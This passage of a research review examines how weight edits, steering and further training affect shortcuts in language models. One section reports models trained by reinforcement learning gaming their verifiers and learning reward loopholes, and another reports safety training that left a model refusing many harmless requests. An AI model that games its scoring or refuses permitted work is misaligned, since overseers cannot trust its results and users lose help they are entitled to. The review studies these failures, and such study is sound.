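*Keel* also compares the edit with *budget forcing*, which changes no weights but cuts the reasoning off near the token limit and makes the model answer. On the 2-billion-parameter model, budget forcing alone raised average accuracy from 65.2% to 71.3%, and combining it with the edit raised accuracy to 72.3%, so much of the benefit came from getting the model to answer at all.

A loop may be unusually easy to break because each repetition has to lead to the next, so a disturbance at any of many points could interrupt it. Ling and colleagues found some support for this. The unedited model failed to finish about 90% of questions, and almost every answer that an edit corrected was one the model had never finished. When they replaced the model's proposals with random ones, the best resulting model scored 32.8% on GSM8K, compared with 31.9% for the best model from self-editing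 under the same rules.

Most random edits still did nothing or made the model worse. Of 352 edits tested individually on GSM8K, 24 raised accuracy by more than chance variation could explain and 78 lowered it. On MATH500, random search found no improvement, while self-editing reached 17.3% with the same budget. The choice of edit therefore matters, but a successful edit doesn't require understanding the failure. According to the model's output, the edit that led to a GSM8K score of 61.0% was meant to undo an accidental multiplication by −1.9795, but it multiplied by about that number again.

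### When the failure is not a loop

Edits have been much less successful at improving models that rarely repeat themselves. Ling and colleagues report that, in earlier work by Takehi and colleagues, Astra could not improve one such model, Google's small Gemma 3 270M.

Hu and colleagues ran 16 searches for edits to Qwen3.5-0.8B and the 9-billion-parameter version. In each, Astra could make up to 50 requests to test the model, and it could keep the original weights if no edit seemed reliable. It did so in six searches. These are some of the changes in accuracy, in percentage points:

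| Model and test | Best change during the search | Change on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8B, mathematics | +43.8 | +29.5 |
| 0.8B, following instructions | +43.8 | +36.7 |
| 0.8B, scientific programming | +38.9 | 0.0 |
| 0.8B, medicine (edit discarded) | +17.2 | +0.2 |
| 9B, mathematics (edit discarded) | +29.7 | −0.4 |
| 9B, scientific problems | +12.5 | +3.0 |

The middle column shows the best result of many attempts, so some of these gains were probably luck. The larger model also had little room to improve in mathematics, where it already scored 97.7% on the new questions. But the small model scored 10.6% in medicine and zero in scientific programming, so lack of room can't explain those failures. That model may have lacked the knowledge or skill, which this kind of search is unlikely to supply by changing a few weights.

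One unsuccessful search is weak evidence that no edit would work. Hu and colleagues searched three times for a mathematics edit to the small model, and the edits they found raised scores on new questions by 29.5, 5.0 and 27.3 points. All three changed the same part of the last layer, but the best changed 1,023 weights and the worst more than a million.

*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026), a second paper from the group behind *Keel*, gives a similar example, in which the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 edited itself. In one session, the model found a direction that separated finished answers from those that ran out of tokens. Removing it in a late layer made the model worse. The model then moved to layer 8 of 64, estimated the direction from more answers and removed only 5% of it, which raised accuracy on new problems from 57.2% to 58.3%. The two attempts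 differed in more than the layer, but a researcher who had stopped after the first would have wrongly concluded that removing the direction does not help.

The best edit in this study raised accuracy by 6.6 points by increasing a set of constants throughout the network, and again fewer answers ran out of tokens. Five of the eight sessions in that series ended without an edit. Smaller versions did worse, and the 9-billion-parameter model submitted an edit that lowered its accuracy from 47.5% to zero.

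Fan and colleagues also damaged a model in a known place by filling eight rows of one weight matrix with large random numbers, which reduced its accuracy from 58.5% to zero. The 27-billion-parameter model, told only that some values were corrupted, identified the damaged matrix and limited the extreme values in it and in 19 others. Together, these changes raised accuracy to 33.0%, while the change to the damaged matrix alone raised it to 55.0%. A local edit can therefore work very well when the fault is in one place, but a shortcut that develops over many training examples may not be so concentrated.

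### A better score without better answers

*Scalpel and Brush* (Koltcov, Ignatenko and colleagues, 2026) describes the clearest change to an ordinary default. An agent running on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash edited Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, a small mathematics model, to raise the model's BLEU score on differential equations. BLEU measures how closely an answer's text matches a reference text, so two correct solutions can score differently if they use different notation.

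The agent changed at most 0.0084% of the weights. The BLEU score rose by 24–32% on one type of equation, and to between 1.8 and 2.5 times its original value on another. But when the researchers substituted the solutions back into the equations, the share of correct solutions had not changed. The edits had only made the model write its formulas in the style of the references, which put powers in braces, as in x^{2}.

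The model's usual notation is a default by the definition used here. A small weight edit replaced it, but an instruction in the prompt didn't have the same effect. The usual notation isn't a shortcut, because either notation can express the right answer. If the researchers had checked only the score the agent was trying to raise, they might have reported that the model had become better at mathematics.

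In the other task, labeling short comments with one of seven emotions, the edits produced a real improvement. The score, averaged across the seven labels with a maximum of 1, rose from 0.100 to between 0.396 and 0.451 on one hidden set of comments, and by a similar amount on another. Only part of this gain came from the model giving valid labels more often. A standard statistical classifier, written into weights that the agent had chosen, scored 0.424 on the first set, so editing those weights helped even without the agent's exact values. But the test doesn't include a misleading cue, so it can't show whether the original errors came from shortcuts.

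### Edits aimed at truthfulness and bias

Some researchers have targeted behaviours closer to a shortcut. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, tried to make models refuse harmful requests, prefer true statements to plausible false ones, or reason more briefly. For each behaviour, they took the average difference between a layer's output when a model showed the behaviour and when it didn't. They then measured how closely each attention head's or neuron's average output pointed in that direction, as a cosine similarity g. The size of the edit to each component is

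λ = sign(g) × max(|g| − ρα, 0) / (ρ(1 − α))

where ρ limits the overall size of the edit and α determines how many components it leaves alone. With ρ = 0.2 and α = 0.8, the threshold ρα is 0.16. A head with g = 0.10 stays as it was, one with g = 0.26 gets an edit of 0.10/0.04 = 2.5, and one with g = −0.26 gets −2.5, which weakens its contribution along the direction.

These edits produced better trade-offs than three methods that alter activations while the model runs. At the same accuracy on ordinary tasks, they did 9.8% better on truthfulness than the strongest of those methods. The best edits for truthfulness and refusal mainly changed a few attention heads, while the best edits for shorter reasoning changed neurons in many layers. Syed shortened a different model's reasoning by editing 140 weights, mostly on attention outputs, so this pattern may depend on the method or the model.

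The edit that produces the higher truthfulness score can also leave the model unable to do ordinary tasks. When the researchers let the edit change every component a little, Llama 3 8B scored 58.0% on truthfulness, compared with 53.1% with the selective edit. But its accuracy on ordinary tasks was zero, compared with 62.7%.

Shorter reasoning also seems to lower accuracy on hard questions. With the standard edit, Qwen3-4B-Thinking used an average of 5,299 tokens on graduate-level science questions and got 44.4% right. With a variant that changed how the edit responds to inputs, it used 8,780 tokens and got 67.5% right. On school mathematics, accuracy differed by only two points. An edit that makes a model stop sooner could therefore make it skip reasoning steps on the questions that most need them.

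Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBias*, worked directly on biases, but by steering, which changes a model's activations and leaves its weights alone. They wrote pairs of prompts that described a mental habit, such as preferring the first item in a list, and either encouraged or discouraged relying on it. The average difference between the activations gave a direction v, which they subtracted at a chosen strength α:

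h′ = h − αv

Here h is the list of numbers at one position. Syed's edit also adds nearly the same list at every position, so a weight edit could have a similar effect to this kind of steering.

In Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, steering reduced the share of biased answers by 26% to 32%. Llama lost less than one point on average across 25 ordinary benchmarks. Qwen lost 19.0 points when steered against errors of judgement, such as anchoring, and 10.8 when steered against errors caused by how information is presented. It lost about a point or less when steered against social stereotypes or survey-style response habits.

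However, random directions also reduced bias, and the directions Huang and colleagues found did only 1.6% better. A direction from one family of biases also worked about as well on the others. Much of the effect may therefore come from disturbing the model in general. For example, both models chose the first option in survey questions about 77% of the time, compared with 37% by chance, so a disturbance that made their choices more random would reduce this bias. General disturbance is a less convincing explanation for Llama, which kept nearly all of its accuracy elsewhere.

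### What a direct test would need

None of these experiments used a weight edit to remove a shortcut and then tested the model on cases where the cue is reliable. The closest is still the GPT-2 film-review model, in which Eshuijs and colleagues removed most of the harm from planted actor names by switching off three attention heads. A developer could do much the same permanently by setting those heads' output weights to zero, but this would not show what happens when a cue is useful, because the planted names had no legitimate use.

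The car-wash question is a better test than looping because the right response to a short distance depends on the errand, whereas a loop needs the same correction every time. The test should therefore use paired questions and score selectivity, as CORE-100 does.

One pair isn't enough, because an edit that acts like a constant can pass it. At 10 metres, Li and colleagues measured these preferences for walking in Qwen3-14B, in log-odds. Suppose an edit lowers every score by 14:

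| | Coffee shop at 10 m | Car wash at 10 m |
|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | +17.8 (walk) | +11.8 (walk) |
| After the edit | +3.8 (walk) | −2.2 (drive) |

Both answers are now right, but distance has the same effect on the car-wash score as before. The edit has only made the model more likely to recommend driving, and it will start to do so for coffee shops that are still within easy walking distance. Repeating Li and colleagues' distance sweep after the edit would show this, because the car-wash curve would still slope instead of being flat.

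The test would also need to compare the chosen edit with random edits of the same size, and repeat the comparison at several sizes. One control should train weights at random positions, as Syed did, and another should make random changes without training, as Ling and colleagues did. If these controls work as well as the chosen edit, that edit's success is weak evidence of where the shortcut is.

Researchers should look for the edit on one set of scenarios, choose its strength on a second and test it on a third with new wordings and errands. The third set would help show whether the model has only learned to answer "drive" whenever it reads "car wash". The tyre-shop question would be a useful check, as would questions where the tempting cue is a low price. Ordinary tests of reasoning and knowledge would show whether the edit damaged other abilities.

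*Keel* gives another reason to measure log-odds as well as accuracy. An editor that can test a model on only a few hundred questions can't distinguish a gain of a few points from noise, and editors asked only to raise accuracy mostly made no edit.

If the edit failed, several independent searches would help rule out bad luck, and freezing the other components would show whether they had compensated. The researchers should also try the same editing method on the planted actor names. If it failed there too, the problem would probably be the method, and the first failure would be weak evidence about whether the car-wash shortcut is redundant.

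## Does further training remove a shortcut or cover it?

Further training can stop a model from following a shortcut while leaving much of the shortcut in the network. In some classifiers, retraining only the last layer works about as well as retraining the whole network, which suggests the model had already learned what it needed for the right answer but relied on it too little. But training against one cue can make a model rely more on another.

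### Adding counterexamples

The most direct remedy is to add training examples in which the cue points to the wrong answer. McCoy and colleagues generated such examples from templates. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton paid workers to reverse the verdict of film reviews while changing as little else as possible (*Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, 2019). One worker made a positive review negative by changing "is fantastic" to "is supposed to be fantastic".

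Both versions of a review have the same genre, so genre can't predict the verdict in a training set that contains both. This lowers q for genre to 50% in the earlier formula, 2q(1 − q), and the signal left to a better rule returns to its full value of 0.5.

The researchers trained a small network that reads the words in sequence. Its accuracy was:

| Training reviews | Original test reviews | Edited test reviews |
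|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.3% | 55.7% |
| Edited | 62.5% | 89.1% |
| Both | 81.7% | 92.0% |

A network trained only on the edited reviews did badly on the originals, probably because the edits have their own patterns, such as added qualifiers. A network trained on both did better on both tests, but it also had twice as many examples. The same group of workers edited the training and test reviews, so part of the gain on the edited test reviews may come from learning how those workers edit.

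For entailment, workers also rewrote the premise and kept the hypothesis, so the same hypothesis appeared with all three labels. A network given only the hypotheses classified 69% of the original pairs correctly. When it was trained on hypotheses from the mix of original and edited pairs, it did little better than guessing, so the edits had removed most of the cue from the data. But the models learned the task from this mix, so the result doesn't show that a model would drop a cue it had already learned.

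Counterexamples of this kind are expensive. The final datasets contain about 11,500 edited examples and cost $10,778.

### Giving more weight to the worst group

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, used the exceptions to the shortcut that were already in the data. They grouped the examples by label and by whether the cue was present. For MNLI, which has three labels, the cue was a negation word such as "never", so there were six groups. The smallest, entailed pairs with a negation, had 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples.

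Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples. Their method, *group DRO* (distributionally robust optimisation), minimises the loss of the group where the model does worst:

max over groups g of (average loss in g)

During training, the method keeps raising the weight of groups with a high loss. We can see the effect in the earlier example, where a cue is right 95% of the time and the model follows it with 95% confidence. The average signal was then 0.095 for the better rule and zero for the cue. If the exceptions get the same total weight as the other examples, the signals become

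rule: 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.5

cue: 0.5 × 0.05 − 0.5 × 0.95 = −0.45

so training strengthens the rule and weakens the cue. This stops working once the model has memorised the exceptions. Sagawa and colleagues found this problem in BERT on MNLI and in an image network that judged hair colour:

| Training | MNLI, average | MNLI, worst group | Hair colour, average | Hair colour, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
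| Ordinary, to the end | 82.5% | 65.7% | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| Group DRO, to the end | 82.0% | 66.4% | 94.7% | 41.1% |
| Ordinary, stopped early | 82.8% | 66.0% | 94.6% | 25.0% |
| Group DRO, stopped early | 81.4% | 77.7% | 91.8% | 88.3% |

After full training, the models got at least 99% of the training examples right in every group. Stopping early left errors for group DRO to correct. A strong penalty on large weights helped similarly on the hair colour task, but it didn't help BERT.

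The method needs a group label for every training example, so developers have to know the cue in advance.

### Retraining only the last layer

The last layer of a classifier turns the features computed by the rest of the network into a score for each label. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested whether a biased classifier still had good features. They trained a network as usual, then replaced its last layer with a new one fitted on a small set of examples with equal numbers from each group, keeping all the other weights fixed.

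They had reason to expect this to work from an experiment with photographs of birds pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. In training, the background matched the type of bird 95% of the time. The network's accuracy on its worst group was 73.8%, but rose to 93.7% when plain grey replaced the backgrounds. For a network trained without any mismatched backgrounds, the same change raised accuracy from 38.4% to 94%. A network trained only on birds against grey reached 95.5%, so the others had learned to recognise birds almost as well.

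Retraining the last layer improved the worst group on all four main datasets. BERT was the model for the two that consist of text:

| Dataset | Worst group, ordinary | Worst group, new last layer | Worst group, group DRO | Average, ordinary → new last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% | 98.1% → 94.2% |
| Hair colour | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% | 95.3% → 91.3% |
| MNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% | 82.8% → 82.1% |
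| Toxic comments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% | 92.1% → 87.2% |

Average accuracy fell because the cue helps with most ordinary examples.

These results suggest that developers can reduce a model's reliance on a shortcut without removing it from every layer. The earlier layers still compute the background or the negation, but the new last layer gives it less weight. Retraining that layer also changes few weights. In a standard-size BERT it receives 768 numbers, so for three labels it has about 2,300 weights, and retraining it is close to a localised weight edit. The worst-group score covers both cases where the cue is right and cases where it is misleading.

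But the network must already have learned the good features. Kirichenko and colleagues repeated an experiment that Shah and colleagues had used to demonstrate simplicity bias, in which each image shows a digit above a car or a truck. When the digit predicted the label in 95% or 99% of the training images, the network's features still distinguished cars from trucks well. When the digit always predicted the label, the features lacked much of the information needed to tell cars from trucks.

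Some preferences also depend on layers before the last. Standard image networks tend to classify by texture when texture and shape conflict, and one such network classified by shape in 21.4% of these cases. Fitting a new last layer on images with misleading textures raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on such images raised it to 81.4%.

The method is also harder to apply to a chatbot. A chatbot's last layer scores every token in the vocabulary for every kind of question, so changing that layer to fix advice about errands could affect anything else the model writes. The MNLI result concerns negation, so it doesn't show whether a new last layer would fix the word-overlap errors on HANS.

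### What stays in the network after training

If further training mainly changes how much weight a model gives a cue, the cue should still be detectable afterwards. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (Mendelson and Belinkov, 2021) found that the more a method pushed a model towards unbiased answers, the more information about the bias the model's activations contained. However, *Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding* (2022) describes a method that made several biases harder to extract.

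A detectable cue is not necessarily a problem, because correct answers can depend on it too, as they do on word matching in BERT.

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, examined what fine-tuning does to an existing ability. They pretrained small transformers to count letters in artificial strings, mostly the letter "a", and then fine-tuned them to count "b". In some training sets, every string had exactly one more "b" than "a", so a model could answer correctly by counting the "a"s and adding one. For a string with four "a"s, this shortcut gives five, which is right if the string has five "b"s but wrong if it has nine.

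Models that had almost never counted "b" in pretraining did well only when this cue held. Models with more practice at counting "b" learned not to rely on the cue, as long as the cue sometimes failed during fine-tuning. So the abilities a model has before fine-tuning affect whether it learns a shortcut during fine-tuning.

Jain and colleagues call the added step a *wrapper*, a small change on top of an ability that stays mostly intact. After fine-tuning with a low learning rate (small changes per step), removing 5 to 15 neurons made the model count "a" again and damaged its performance on "b". A probe could usually still recover the number of "a"s from the activations.

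They also tried *reverse fine-tuning*, which means training the model on the old task again. When pretraining had included enough practice with "b", the ability to count "a" returned within 100 to 1,000 steps. Models that had learned the shortcut needed about 3,000 steps, compared with 4,500 for a model that had previously learned only to count "b", so the old ability helped but saved only about a third of the training.

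A second experiment used small language models that write children's stories. Jain and colleagues trained them to stop writing plot twists, and then to write twists again. The most effective of three methods reduced the share of stories with a twist to 12%. After 30 steps of reverse training, the share was 56%, compared with 31% for a model that had never seen twists in pretraining. Nearly all the published percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, so each probably comes from only about 16 stories, and the difference could be due to chance. The loss curves are better evidence, because the comparison models never reached the low loss that the fine-tuned models reached within 300 steps.

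### Drifting back towards pretraining

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, make a stronger claim, that models tend to return to what they learned in pretraining. They argue that the size of a dataset determines how firmly a model holds on to it. Let D₁ be the pretraining data and D₂ the much smaller fine-tuning set. When a little new data arrives, their theorem predicts that the model's fit to D₂ worsens faster than its fit to D₁ by a factor of roughly

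k = |D₁| / |D₂|

If the pretraining set is a thousand times larger, the model loses its fit to the fine-tuning data about a thousand times as fast. But the theorem assumes the model learns all the data together, whereas fine-tuning comes after pretraining.

One study tested whether models resist fine-tuning by saving three versions of a model at successive stages of it. Training later versions on the answers of earlier ones, which moves them back towards pretraining, gave a lower loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons, across three Llama models and three datasets. The gap was sometimes substantial (0.227 against 0.323) and sometimes negligible (0.1719 against 0.1721). The lower loss could reflect resistance to fine-tuning, but it could also mean that the earlier versions wrote more predictable text, which would be easier for any model to learn.

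In the other main experiment, the researchers trained Gemma-2B and Llama 2 7B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews or safe replies, and then on 100 to 2,000 negative reviews or unsafe replies. Models given more of the initial training started with higher scores, but their scores fell faster and ended lower. The initial fall was also faster in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

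This shows that a small amount of opposite training can undo fine-tuning. It is less clear that the models were returning to their pretrained behaviour, since they were trained directly on new examples of negative reviews or unsafe replies. Training on neutral text would be a better test, because the text itself would contain no examples of the old behaviour. Ji and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not test the effect systematically throughout pretraining and alignment.

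### Exchanging one shortcut for another

Developers train many current models with *reinforcement learning*, in which a model writes answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Anything that raises the score without improving the answer can become a new shortcut. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) reports that models trained in this way exploited weaknesses in the scoring program instead of working out a general rule, especially on complex tasks and when they had more computation for reasoning. In *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026), models trained with deliberately flawed rewards learned the loophole and lost their ability to reason through the task.

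A scoring model can have its own shortcuts, such as giving higher scores to long or neatly formatted answers. *DynaCF* (2026) warns that training on such a model's scores can amplify these shortcuts. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) also includes flattery and tone, and notes that labels for these features are hard to obtain.

In *DeShortcut-Align*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured how models exchanged one cue for another. They trained reasoning models with 4 to 14 billion parameters to refuse harmful requests. A model can do this by reacting to alarming words, or to the *template*, the fixed text and markers that surround a request. To measure how much a model relied on alarming words, they counted how many harmless requests it refused. To measure how much it relied on the template, they removed the template and recorded how much less often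 the model resisted harmful requests.

They treated the word shortcut by adding harmless requests that contained the alarming words. To treat the template shortcut, they trained the model to give the same answer when it couldn't attend to the template. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the results were:

| Reinforcement learning | Harmless requests refused | Loss without the template |
|---|---|---|
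| No treatment | 74.3% | 6.5 points |
| Words treated | 28.7% | 12.9 points |
| Template treated | 70.0% | 2.6 points |
| Both treated | 31.0% | 3.6 points |

Treating the words alone doubled the model's dependence on the template. This side effect was much smaller in supervised fine-tuning, where the loss rose only from 12.8 to 14.4 points. Treating both cues reduced both problems, but the model still refused 31% of harmless requests, compared with 1.7% before any safety training.

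Liu and colleagues also tried unfamiliar methods of getting the models to answer harmful requests. They take the models' resistance as evidence that no other shortcut had replaced these two, but a model that refused everything would also pass that test.

Training that corrects one shortcut can teach the model another. *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?* (2026) describes models with planted false beliefs, one of which made a model leave out an element equal to a limit n when it counted. The researchers then trained the model on correct answers, but only for cases where this belief caused an error, so every correction taught it to count one more element. The model also began to count too many when no element was equal to n, where the old belief had given the right answer. In one run, the share of these overcounts rose from 7% to 46%.

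The new error appeared in all four runs for this belief. No such error appeared for another belief with equally one-sided corrections, so one-sided training doesn't always have this effect.

The same risk applies to the car wash. A model trained only on errands that require the car might learn to recommend driving everywhere. Many models may already lean that way, since Li and colleagues found that 11 of 14 were less accurate on HOB when the constraint was removed. Including matched errands without the constraint should help, but the gain may not extend to unfamiliar cues. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026), which tests models on ordinary questions that look like riddles, leaves open whether fine-tuning would reduce the errors and whether any improvement would transfer to other tasks.

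### Training compared with a small edit

Training on counterexamples needs the most new data, and group DRO needs the most labels. Last-layer retraining needs group labels only for a small balanced set. Cao, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models*, try to avoid naming the cue. Their method looks for examples that reduce the training loss without moving the weights in a direction that helps on a separate validation set. It changes the training updates to favour more general reasoning. They report better robustness, but the method presumably depends on a validation set in which the cue fails, because the shortcut examples would otherwise look useful.

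Users who can't retrain a model can instead change the cue in the input and combine the model's answers to the different versions. For a film review, this could mean replacing an actor's name with several others. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026), this method substantially reduced reliance on shortcuts, but users still have to know the cue and its possible values.

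Some small edits need very little data, but nobody seems to have shown that an edit can teach a large language model when to rely on a cue. Training with balanced examples can teach this to classifiers, though it lowered average accuracy by 0.7 to 4.9 points in the last-layer experiments. Edits have side effects too, as Syed's did on programming problems.

Neither editing nor further training is clearly more durable. A little reverse training can revive an ability that fine-tuning had suppressed, and one mask restored most of the facts that Holmov and colleagues had edited. A fair comparison would remove the same shortcut from one copy of a model by editing and from another by training, then train both copies further on the same ordinary text. The planted actor names would suit this test because that text could omit them, so any return of the shortcut would have to come from what was still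 in the network.
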